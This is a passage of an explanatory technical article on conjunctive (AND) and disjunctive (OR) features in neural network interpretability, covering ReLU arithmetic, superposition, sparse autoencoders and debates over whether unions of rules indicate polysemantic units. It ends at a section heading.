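# Conjunctive and disjunctive features in neural network interpretation

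## What AND features and OR features are

Researchers often study a small part of a neural network by asking which inputs switch it on. An AND feature is a part that switches on only when several conditions all hold. An OR feature is a part that switches on when at least one of several conditions holds. The names come from Boolean logic, where "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one of them is.

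An AND feature is a part of a network that activates only when several conditions hold together. In a language model, for example, one might activate on the word "Peace" when the previous word is "Nobel", but not on "Nobel Prize" or "Peace Corps". An OR feature activates when any one of several conditions holds. One might activate in passages that mention Socrates and in passages that mention Los Angeles, although the two are unrelated. The inputs that activate a part most strongly may not be enough to tell which kind of feature it is, and the two kinds support quite different claims about what the network computes.

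### Units and circuits

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then computes new lists from old ones, layer by layer. Each entry in such a list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

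Many neurons respond to things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), uses a stricter test, which requires both that a neuron activate strongly on two distinct concepts and that intervening on those activations change the behaviour associated with each.

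The usual explanation for polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to unrelated things, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. Superposition is one hypothesis about why we observe polysemanticity, which could also have other causes.

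If superposition is the problem, individual neurons are the wrong units to study. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, wider network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. The SAE they studied most closely used 4,096 latents to reconstruct the activations of 512 neurons. A transcoder has the same architecture but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE learns to reproduce the activations it receives, while a transcoder learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents stand in for the layer's computation.

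In both cases a standard latent computes ReLU(w·x + b), a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. Neurons do the same arithmetic, so the word "unit" can cover both neurons and latents. "Feature" has a less settled meaning. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space that tracks one concept and has a causal role in how that concept shows up in behaviour. The Socrates-or-Los-Angeles unit is hard to count as a single feature under that definition. In the phrases "AND feature" and "OR feature", the word means a unit with that logical form.

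Units matter mostly as parts of circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think produces some behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. To understand a circuit, a researcher needs to know what activates each node.

### Conditions, rules and disjunctive normal form

A condition is a property of the input, or an earlier feature, that is either present (1) or absent (0) when the network evaluates the unit. A rule is a set of conditions that together suffice to make the unit fire, and that would no longer suffice if any were removed. "Nobel", "Peace" and a mention of Oslo would suffice, but they are not a rule because "Nobel" and "Peace" are enough without Oslo.

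An AND feature has one rule with several conditions, all of which must be met. An OR feature has several rules, any one of which is enough. Each of those rules is called a disjunct.

Logicians have a standard way to write this down, called disjunctive normal form (DNF): an OR of ANDs. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026), a paper on classifiers that people can read, gives the example

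(f₁ ∧ f₂ ∧ f₆) ∨ (f₃ ∧ f₄) ∨ (f₅)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula comes out true if f₁, f₂ and f₆ all hold, or if f₃ and f₄ both hold, or if f₅ holds alone. Each bracket is a rule in the sense above. The formula also describes a two-layer network, with an AND gate for each bracket in the first layer and a single OR gate on top. In this notation the Nobel unit is (Nobel ∧ Peace) and the other unit is (Socrates) ∨ (Los Angeles).

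Every yes-or-no function of yes-or-no conditions has a DNF. One can build it by listing each combination of conditions on which the unit fires, writing each combination as an AND, and joining the ANDs with ORs. Because a DNF always exists, we learn about a particular unit only from how many rules remain after pruning and which conditions they combine.

Conditions can also be negative, requiring that something be absent. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) analyzed the attention layers of GPT-2 small, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. One of their SAE latents fires on "com" at the end of a web address, when "://" came earlier, unless the text also contains "twitter". This is a single rule with three conditions, (:// ∧ com ∧ not twitter). They found signs of such absence rules in over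 a quarter of features even in the first layer.

### The arithmetic

With 0/1 conditions, a single ReLU can compute an AND. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the identity ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ ∧ x₂. For the Nobel unit:

| x₁: previous word is "Nobel" | x₂: this word is "Peace" | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
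| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bias of −1 cancels whichever condition turns up alone. For n conditions a bias of −(n − 1) does the same job.

Take the bias away and either condition will do:

| x₁: mentions Socrates | x₂: mentions Los Angeles | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | x₁ ∨ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) differs from a true OR. A true OR saturates, meaning that once one condition holds, a second adds nothing, whereas the second condition increases the output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂). In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the adding version an ADDER gate, because it behaves differently when parts of a circuit are removed. Removing one input weakens the output of an ADDER but leaves the output of an OR unchanged as long as the other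 input is present. A network can build the saturating version with one ReLU and a subtraction, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The ReLU fires only when neither condition holds, and the next layer subtracts its output from 1.

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is an OR feature in the sense that it fires if either condition is present, but the strength of its activation is a sum. This difference matters only when both conditions are present, which will seldom happen if they are rare and unrelated. Few passages, for example, mention both Socrates and Los Angeles.

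The AND unit's bias of −1 works only if no input can exceed 1, and real activations have no such limit. If x₁ stands for an earlier feature that reaches 2.5 while x₂ is 0, the unit outputs 1.5, even though only one condition is present. Whether a unit computes an AND therefore depends on the range of its inputs as well as on its weights and bias. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to Boolean features among the limitations of their models.

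Keep the bias at −1 and connect four conditions instead of two, and the result is neither of the textbook cases. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1) stays at 0 when none or one of the four holds, and gives 1, 2 or 3 when two, three or four hold. It fires on 11 of the 16 possible inputs. Its DNF has six rules, one for each pair:

(x₁∧x₂) ∨ (x₁∧x₃) ∨ (x₁∧x₄) ∨ (x₂∧x₃) ∨ (x₂∧x₄) ∨ (x₃∧x₄)

A feature can look like an AND because no single condition is sufficient, and also like an OR because no single condition is necessary. Strictly, such a feature has several rules, each of which is an AND.

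Suppose a network has to compute the AND of every pair of conditions in a set. It could use one "monosemantic" neuron per pair, as Hänni and colleagues call them, but 1,000 conditions would require 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues show that the network can instead use neurons with a bias of −1, each connected to a random subset of the conditions, so that each neuron fires when at least two conditions in its subset are on. A later step reads off the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both conditions. If both are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the group fires by mistake only if its subset contains another active condition, and few subsets do when few conditions are active at once.

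*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) restates the result that, for a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows with the eighth power of log m, where m is the number of conditions, or roughly with the square root of m if the conditions are themselves represented in superposition. This saves neurons only when m is very large. For 1,000 conditions, the eighth power of the logarithm is about five million, ten times the number of pairs. Still, the construction proves that a network can compute clean ANDs using neurons that are each an OR of many ANDs, which is one of several proposed reasons why unions turn up in networks.

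There are also ORs of ANDs that one ReLU cannot compute. Take a unit meant to fire on "Nobel Peace" and "Los Angeles" but not on the crossed pairs "Nobel Angeles" and "Los Peace". Give the four words weights n, p, l and a, and call the bias b. Firing on the two intended pairs requires n + p + b > 0 and l + a + b > 0, so the sum of the four weights plus 2b must be greater than zero. Not firing on the crossed pairs requires n + a + b ≤ 0 and l + p + b ≤ 0, so the same sum must be zero or less. No choice of weights and bias can satisfy all four conditions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU latent as firing on one side of a flat boundary, and no flat boundary separates these four points correctly. An earlier layer has to detect at least one of the phrases first, which gives the unit easier conditions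 to satisfy.

### One rule or many depends on the vocabulary

Any count of rules depends on the input vocabulary, the list of conditions used to write them.

One of the patterns Friedman and colleagues describe is "[Canadian city] … speaks", which promotes the prediction "English". In terms of categories, this is one rule that requires a Canadian city earlier in the text and "speaks" as the current word. But in the first layer of a transformer, each input corresponds to one token (a word or piece of a word), so the unit is written as (Vancouver ∨ Toronto ∨ …) ∧ speaks. Expanding this expression gives a separate AND for each city, such as "Vancouver … speaks" and "Toronto … speaks". Fifty cities therefore give 50 rules, and allowing "spoke" and "speaking" as well raises the count to 150, even though the unit has not gained 100 new meanings.

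The number of rules grows quickly when an AND of ORs is multiplied out. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained a small network with 16 inputs on an AND of eight clauses, each an OR of two different inputs. Multiplying out that formula gives 2⁸ = 256 rules of eight conditions each. The trained weights encoded a different representation of the same function, and the paper suggests, based on this one example, that such networks tend towards DNF.

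Friedman and colleagues describe a feature as the disjunction of its individual rules, and find that around 100 such rules describe a majority of features well. Some features come close to a single rule. One fires on "then" when "If" came earlier, and that pair explains most of its behaviour. Another fires in many kinds of passages about cars and needs a long list of pairs, with "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" on one side and "sober", "cruise" and "seat" on the other. The car feature's description is a large OR, but most of its length comes from writing "something about vehicles" one word at a time.

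A finer vocabulary can also turn a single condition into an AND. "Los Angeles" was one condition in the table above, but as tokens it is "Los" followed by "Angeles", so the Socrates unit becomes (Socrates) ∨ (Los ∧ Angeles). One ReLU can still compute this, with a weight of 2 on "Socrates", a weight of 1 on each of "Los" and "Angeles", and a bias of −1.

A coarser vocabulary merges several rules into one. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens that most directly excite one transcoder latent in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are five rules, or one if the vocabulary includes "ending of a European surname, most often a Polish one". Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the set of inputs on which a neuron fires as a concept, so a neuron covering tigers and cars is polysemantic only relative to human words. A comment under *superposition is not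 just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The activation rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher dismisses the direction as polysemantic.

The entropy case shows that a missing word can make one rule look like two, but it doesn't show that every OR comes from a missing word. Anyone can coin a term for "Socrates or Los Angeles" and then describe the unit with one rule, but the term explains nothing beyond that unit. The concept of entropy is justified because it helps us predict many other things. A rule count is meaningful only if the vocabulary is justified independently of the unit under study.

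### Three things people call OR

Much of the confusion over OR features arises because people use "OR" for unrelated rules, variants of a category, and redundant routes.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) includes OR formulas that join related concepts and others that join unrelated ones. The paper labels neurons in image models with logical combinations of visual concepts and scores each formula by how much it overlaps with the neuron's activity. For one neuron, the best single label, "indoor greenhouse", scores 0.098, and "indoor greenhouse OR greenhouse OR vegetable garden" scores 0.130. The paper classifies that neuron as a plant neuron. It classifies others as polysemantic, including one for mountains and highways and one for dining rooms, fire escapes and other concepts. These formulas all use OR, and the plant neuron differs from the others because people judge that its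 concepts belong together. Both of its scores are low, which suggests that even the longer formula misses much of what the neuron does.

Without a qualifier, "OR feature" means a unit with unrelated rules, such as the one that responds to either Socrates or Los Angeles. A unit for Canadian cities is an OR over variants, which can be described as a single condition if the vocabulary includes the category "Canadian city".

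An OR can also join redundant paths inside the network that lead to the same result. Chen and colleagues describe a model with two identical, separate paths that meet in an OR gate, so either path alone can produce the behaviour. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates tended to connect paths with different functions that were all necessary. Unlike Socrates and Los Angeles, which mostly appear in different texts, backup paths can both be active on the same text, so disabling one in a patching experiment may change nothing. A unit fed by two backup paths can still have a simple meaning. If both paths indicate that the last two words were "Nobel Peace", the unit is an OR over its incoming connections and an AND over the words.

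## The view that a clean feature has one rule and a union is a mixture

On one common view, "Nobel Peace" is a proper feature, while "Socrates or Los Angeles" is two features that a researcher has failed to separate because they chose the wrong unit to study. Much of the work on SAEs assumes something like this, since researchers train SAEs to replace neurons that respond to many things with latents that each respond to one.

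### What follows when a unit fires

Bricken and colleagues set three requirements for a useful decomposition of a layer: a researcher can describe the inputs that activate each feature, can describe the feature's effects on later layers in a way that fits the first description, and can account for a good part of what the layer does using the features together. A union can meet the first requirement, because "Socrates or Los Angeles" may be an accurate description. The second is harder to meet because a neuron that fires adds a fixed direction to the layer's output, scaled by its activation. If that direction makes "Plato" a more likely next word, it does so in passages about Los Angeles too, and other units have to cancel the effect.

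Unions also make poor detectors. If one passage in 10,000 mentions Socrates and nine in 10,000 mention Los Angeles, someone who uses the OR unit to find passages about Socrates will be wrong about nine times in ten. The Nobel unit fires only when both words are present. A silent OR unit is more informative than a silent AND unit, because it rules out both Socrates and Los Angeles, while a silent AND unit leaves open which condition failed. But sparse units are silent on nearly every input, so most of the information comes from their firings.

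Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, raises the same problem for steering, where a researcher switches a unit on to change a model's behaviour. If the unit blends two concepts, the intervention also has effects in contexts unrelated to the intended one. (A union of Canadian cities mostly escapes these objections, because one description covers them all.)

Supporters of this view don't need every clean feature to have its own neuron. Zhang and colleagues consider groups of neurons and ask which inputs activate every neuron in a group. A neuron that responds to tigers and cars is ambiguous by itself, but if a second neuron responds to tigers and boats, the two fire together only on tigers. Taking 100 neurons one or two at a time gives up to 5,050 groups. However, the inputs that activate a whole group of ReLU units form a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its members.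 If examples of something else lie between the examples of a concept, no group of ReLU units can isolate that concept.

### Why a network would build unions

The usual explanation for why training produces unions, despite their awkwardness, is that they save neurons and do little harm as long as their conditions seldom hold at the same time.

Suppose a layer of four neurons has to represent six unrelated conditions. With one condition per neuron, two conditions are left out. But four neurons form six pairs, so each condition can activate its own pair. Every neuron is then an OR of three unrelated conditions, but the pair that fires identifies the condition. Mistakes arise only when two or more conditions hold at once. For example, the conditions assigned to pairs 1-2 and 3-4 together activate all four neurons, as do those assigned to pairs 1-3 and 2-4. If each condition holds independently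 on 1% of inputs, two or more hold at once on about 0.15% of inputs, whereas leaving out two conditions would cause mistakes on about 2%.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out the same tradeoff for two conditions stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both hold, which makes h zero. If each holds with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one condition and dropping the other. Sharing the number gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

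A network can learn a similar code. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were active at a time. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, the network handled all 100 about equally well. Each input strongly activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs, so every neuron was a union. To check that the set of active neurons identified the input, they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested.

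With ordinary squared error, the same network learned half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, even though the inputs occurred together just as rarely. Rare co-occurrence alone therefore wasn't enough to produce unions. The result also depended on how heavily the loss penalised large errors, such as the error from ignoring an input.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

The neuron-saving explanation relies on superposition, which is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. Rotation is the simplest way to get polysemanticity without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Rotating them back separates the features completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes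 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had room for one neuron per feature. Random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and training may leave them there.

Bricken and colleagues give a more troublesome example. Four conditions, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never hold together, and each is followed by a different word. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on the union of A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

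This case is a problem for the idea that a union always reflects a badly chosen unit. When a union results from rotation or superposition, a better unit exists and a researcher can look for it. Here the network itself has merged A and B, and because the neuron is in the same state for both, nothing in that layer could separate them. Bricken and colleagues also trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

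### Clean ANDs from neurons that are unions

The best theoretical support for looking beyond single neurons is a construction by Hänni and colleagues for a task they call Universal-AND. Every neuron in the construction is a union, but each pair of conditions has a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of neurons, that computes a clean AND.

A small version, with subsets picked by hand, shows the mechanism. Take eleven conditions and eleven neurons, each neuron with a bias of −1. The first neuron reads conditions 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 with weight 1. Adding 1 to each number gives the second neuron's conditions, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and so on, with 1 following 11. Each neuron fires when at least two of its five conditions hold, which makes it an OR of ten ANDs. Every pair of conditions meets in exactly two neurons. Conditions 1 and 2, for instance, meet in neuron P, which reads 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10,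 and in neuron Q, which reads 1, 2, 6, 9 and 11. The average of P and Q is the readout for "1 and 2":

| Conditions that hold | P | Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as no more than two conditions hold at once, an average above 0.75 means that conditions 1 and 2 both hold. The same is true for the other 54 pairs, so eleven neurons give 55 clean ANDs. In the last row, where three conditions hold, condition 3 triggers P and condition 6 triggers Q, so the readout is 1 even though condition 2 is absent.

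Hänni and colleagues make such accidents rare by averaging over more neurons. With m conditions and d neurons, each neuron reads each condition with probability log²m/√d, so about log⁴m neurons read both conditions in a given pair. If one of the pair holds along with some third condition, only a fraction log²m/√d of those neurons also read the third, and that fraction shrinks as the layer widens. If the number of conditions that hold at once stays below a fixed limit, the readout error is at most a constant multiple of log⁴m/√d, so keeping it below ε requires on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons.

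The saving that was impossible with 1,000 conditions becomes possible with a million. A million conditions form about 500 billion pairs, more than log⁸m/ε², which is about 130 billion for an error of 0.1, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants that the theorem leaves open. For conditions that are themselves in superposition, the paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3), which is larger than the √m in its theorem.

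The result supports the one-rule view in one respect. A researcher who looked only at P would find a mixture of ten pairs, while the clean unit would be the average of P and Q. But Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND, even though such a layer has not learned these ANDs. They conclude that finding a concept with a linear readout may be weak evidence that the model uses it.

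### What training found instead

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on Universal-AND instead of choosing its weights by hand. The inputs were 100 conditions, exactly three of which held at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. Pairs in which both conditions hold are rare, so Newgas weighted the loss to make them count as much as the others.

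The network solved the task with a different circuit from the one Hänni and colleagues had constructed. Most conditions have no effect on a given neuron in their construction, whereas every neuron in the trained network took input from every condition. Each neuron used two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the conditions and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in how they were assigned.

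For any two conditions, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both conditions, B₁ only on the first, B₂ only on the second, and C on neither. Newgas uses a bias of 0.05 for illustration and leaves out the other conditions:

| Neuron class | Neither holds | Only the first holds | Only the second holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
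| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B₁ − B₂ + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an AND. The other 98 conditions add noise to each neuron, but most of it cancels because the readout averages over hundreds of neurons.

With the values above and three conditions present, each of these neurons fires only if its weights on all three are positive, because two positive weights and one negative give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0. In effect, the neuron fires when none of the roughly 25 conditions with negative weights is present, which happens on about 42% of inputs. Formally, this is a single rule, an AND of 25 absences. Probably no one would call it a clean feature, so the one-rule view must also require the rule to be meaningful.

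A shortage of neurons doesn't fully explain this design either. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own, the network used every neuron for every output. Newgas offers two reasons. Averaging over more neurons reduces noise, and by an approximate calculation the variance of the error falls as 1/d, compared with roughly 1/√d for the sparse construction. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many small weights. The design depends on only a few conditions being true at once. When about ten or more were true, training began to produce cruder solutions, including one that output 0.4(x₁ + x₂).

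In these results, each AND is a weighted sum over all the neurons rather than a small, separate piece of the network. A different weighted sum of the same neurons gives x₁ OR x₂, or any other function of the two conditions. A researcher would need a further reason to call the AND the real feature, such as evidence about what later layers read. Newgas had such a reason in this experiment, having trained the readout to compute ANDs, but in a language model nobody knows in advance which functions the later layers use.

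### SAE latents that still blend meanings

SAE latents can be unions too. Levinson studied latents that fire on one word in several senses, such as "cookies" in recipes and in web browsers.

To discourage blending, Levinson trained a second SAE alongside the main one. The main SAE had 20,480 latents and worked on one layer of GPT-2 large, and the second had 1,800. The second SAE was trained to rebuild each main latent's output direction from a small set of shared directions. The main SAE was penalized when this reconstruction was accurate, on the assumption that a direction made of a few common parts is probably a blend.

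Levinson used two measures of success. The first is the average strength of the correlation between the firings of two latents, which fell by 7.5% relative to an SAE trained without the penalty. The second, called fuzzing, measures how well a language model can use an automatically generated description of a latent to tell real activating text from altered text. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and the average rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. However, the SAE's reconstruction error also grew by 9.3%. Substituting its reconstructions for the real activations raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without the penalty.

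These are small gains, and the penalised SAE had the higher fuzzing score in only 51.6% of matched pairs of latents. A stronger penalty made things worse, raising both the correlations and the reconstruction error. The individual examples are more striking, though they don't all point the same way. The first two words below come from GPT-2 large, and the other two from Gemma 2 9B, where Levinson had not finished training the SAEs:

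| Word | Senses | Fuzzing score, blended latent | Fuzzing scores, separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| too | "excessively"; "also" | 0.727 | 0.681; 0.174 |
| let | suggestion; change of topic; permission | 0.641 | 0.646; 0.273; 0.497 |
| cookies | food; web (two latents) | 0.493 | 0.548; 0.345 and 0.541 |
| flash | sudden event; Adobe Flash | 0.602 | 0.363; 0.725 |

The separate latents for "cookies" and "flash" look like real improvements. But in every row at least one separate latent scores below the blend, and for "too" both do. The automatic description of the blended "too" latent mentioned only the sense of excess, yet it still got the highest score in the table. A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe, however many senses the word has, because it has a single rule when described in terms of tokens.

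The penalty also affects latents that aren't unions. Levinson builds on work by Bussmann and colleagues, who found that a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Einstein is all three at once, so that latent is closer to an AND, and Levinson accepts that it may be worth keeping. A latent whose direction is a sum of a few others could fire when any of the parts is present or only when all of them are.

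A compact description may require latents that blend concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, using a toy model where the true concepts are known. They give each latent a score of 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the nearest concept, and average over all latents. A latent that points at one concept scores 0, and a latent halfway between two concepts scores 0.5. They prove that a stricter limit on this score can never reduce the best achievable error for a given number of active latents, and can increase it.

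Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts, i, j and k. It can represent j and k and ignore i, or merge i and j into one latent and keep k separate. Merging gives the smaller error exactly when j appears more often with i than without it. If j appears with i on 6% of inputs and without i on 4%, merging lowers the expected squared error by 0.02.

This looks like the opposite of the argument about neurons, where conditions could share a neuron because they seldom occurred together. A shared neuron causes confusion when its conditions hold at the same time, whereas a merged latent causes errors when one of its concepts is present without the other. We should therefore expect neurons to combine unrelated things and narrow SAEs to combine things that often occur together, which makes the SAE's blends less like "Socrates or Los Angeles". Like Levinson's penalty, the score depends only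 on directions, so a latent halfway between two concepts gets 0.5 whether it fires on either concept or only on both together.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers use substitutes for this score. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of them on published SAEs for Gemma. By their theory, an SAE that uses fewer latents than another and also makes smaller errors should be more polysemantic. AutoInterp, which relies on a language model's judgement much as fuzzing does, put such pairs in the wrong order 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only a weak reason for caution about Levinson's 7.6%, because the theorem describes the best possible SAE for each budget and trained SAEs may fall well short of it. The measures may also miss blending altogether. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports latents that pass existing tests of monosemanticity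 but are polysemantic by a test that accounts for each latent's share of the total activation.

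## The view that logical form does not settle whether a feature is clean

Some researchers reject the idea that one rule makes a feature clean and several rules make it a mixture. They point to units that have several rules but seem to detect a single thing, and to SAE latents that have a single AND rule but probably exist only because of how SAE training works.

### Dog heads, and cats with cars

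In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the units that recognise dogs' heads in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs and has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. For three layers, mirrored groups of units handle left-facing and right-facing heads separately, and each group suppresses the other. Later units take input from both groups and fire on a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

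In logical form, such a unit is (left-facing head) ∨ (right-facing head), and each disjunct is an AND of a snout, fur and other parts in the right places. The mutual suppression also makes the circuit somewhat like XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. But calling the unit a mixture would be strange, because earlier layers already have separate units for left and right, and a dog's breed doesn't depend on which way it is facing.

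Training could instead have produced a simpler unit with one rule, which detects eyes, fur and a snout anywhere nearby. That unit would also fire on heads facing either way, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate design. However, the simpler unit would also fire on a jumble of dog parts, so it is the worse detector here.

Neuron 4e:55, in the same network, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked at images optimised to excite it as strongly as possible, which showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars have in common. Both this neuron and the dog-head unit are ORs, so their logical form doesn't distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call both units "multifaceted", and use "polysemantic" only for units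 whose cases are unrelated.

The distinction affects how hard a circuit is to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can examine separately. The dog-head unit's response to heads facing either left or right doesn't multiply the connections, provided both directions play the same role in the next unit.

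### How many unions make sense

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, the paper by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas that labels neurons with logical formulas, gives some idea of how common coherent unions are. Mu and Andreas studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. For each neuron, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%. The images came with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 concepts, such as "water" and "skyscraper". A formula's score is its intersection over union (IoU):

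IoU = (pixels where the neuron is on and the formula holds) / (pixels where at least one of these is true)

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. At each step, they extended each of the ten best formulas so far with one more concept and kept the ten best results. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099.

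The search does not consider whether concepts are related. Adding a concept with OR raises the score whenever, among the pixels it adds, the ratio of "neuron on" to "neuron off" is higher than the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.05, the neuron only has to be on at about one in 21 of the added pixels. That is still nearly ten times the neuron's overall rate of 0.5%, but the new concept need not be related to the others in the formula.

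To find out which formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas read those of 128 randomly chosen neurons:

| Judgement | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

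By this count 69% of the neurons were meaningful, although nearly all the example formulas are ORs. The cradle, bus and fire escape all have vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. Another neuron's best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

The 69% comes from judging formulas that fit the neurons only loosely, and other readers might sort some of the neurons differently. Someone who notices that cradles and fire escapes both have rails might, with more effort, find something that operating rooms and castles share. The method probably also favours ORs, because two object labels seldom apply to the same pixel, so an AND of two objects matches very little. Still, if these judgements are even roughly right, a rule that treated every union as a mixture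 would misclassify most of the unions in this layer.

### What could unite the cases

Two common arguments for treating a union as one feature are that its disjuncts share a meaning, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads do, and that later layers use the disjuncts in the same way. Olah and colleagues used the second kind of evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are units that respond to curved edges. The units that take input from them detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes, as expected if the curve detectors do detect curves.

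A later unit receives only one number from the dog-head unit, so it trivially treats both directions alike. A unit that read only from neuron 4e:55 would also treat cats and cars alike. The test of use therefore depends on whether later units combine a neuron with others that distinguish its cases.

Olah and colleagues describe a case where that seems to happen. One layer of InceptionV1 has a car detector that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car information is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can recover the dog signal by reading several of these neurons. If later layers have to do this, the network distinguishes the two cases.

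The two tests can disagree. In the example from Bricken and colleagues, a network with a single on-or-off neuron did best when the neuron fired on A or B, even though different words follow A and B. The neuron is a mixture when judged by meaning but one feature when judged by use, since the network makes the same prediction in both cases and has no other neuron to separate them. The test of use describes this network accurately, because the network has no separate category for A.

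Judging a feature by its meaning has a different weakness, because people may not think of the right concept. The comment about entropy on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a thought experiment about this, and the cat-and-car neuron may be a real example.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

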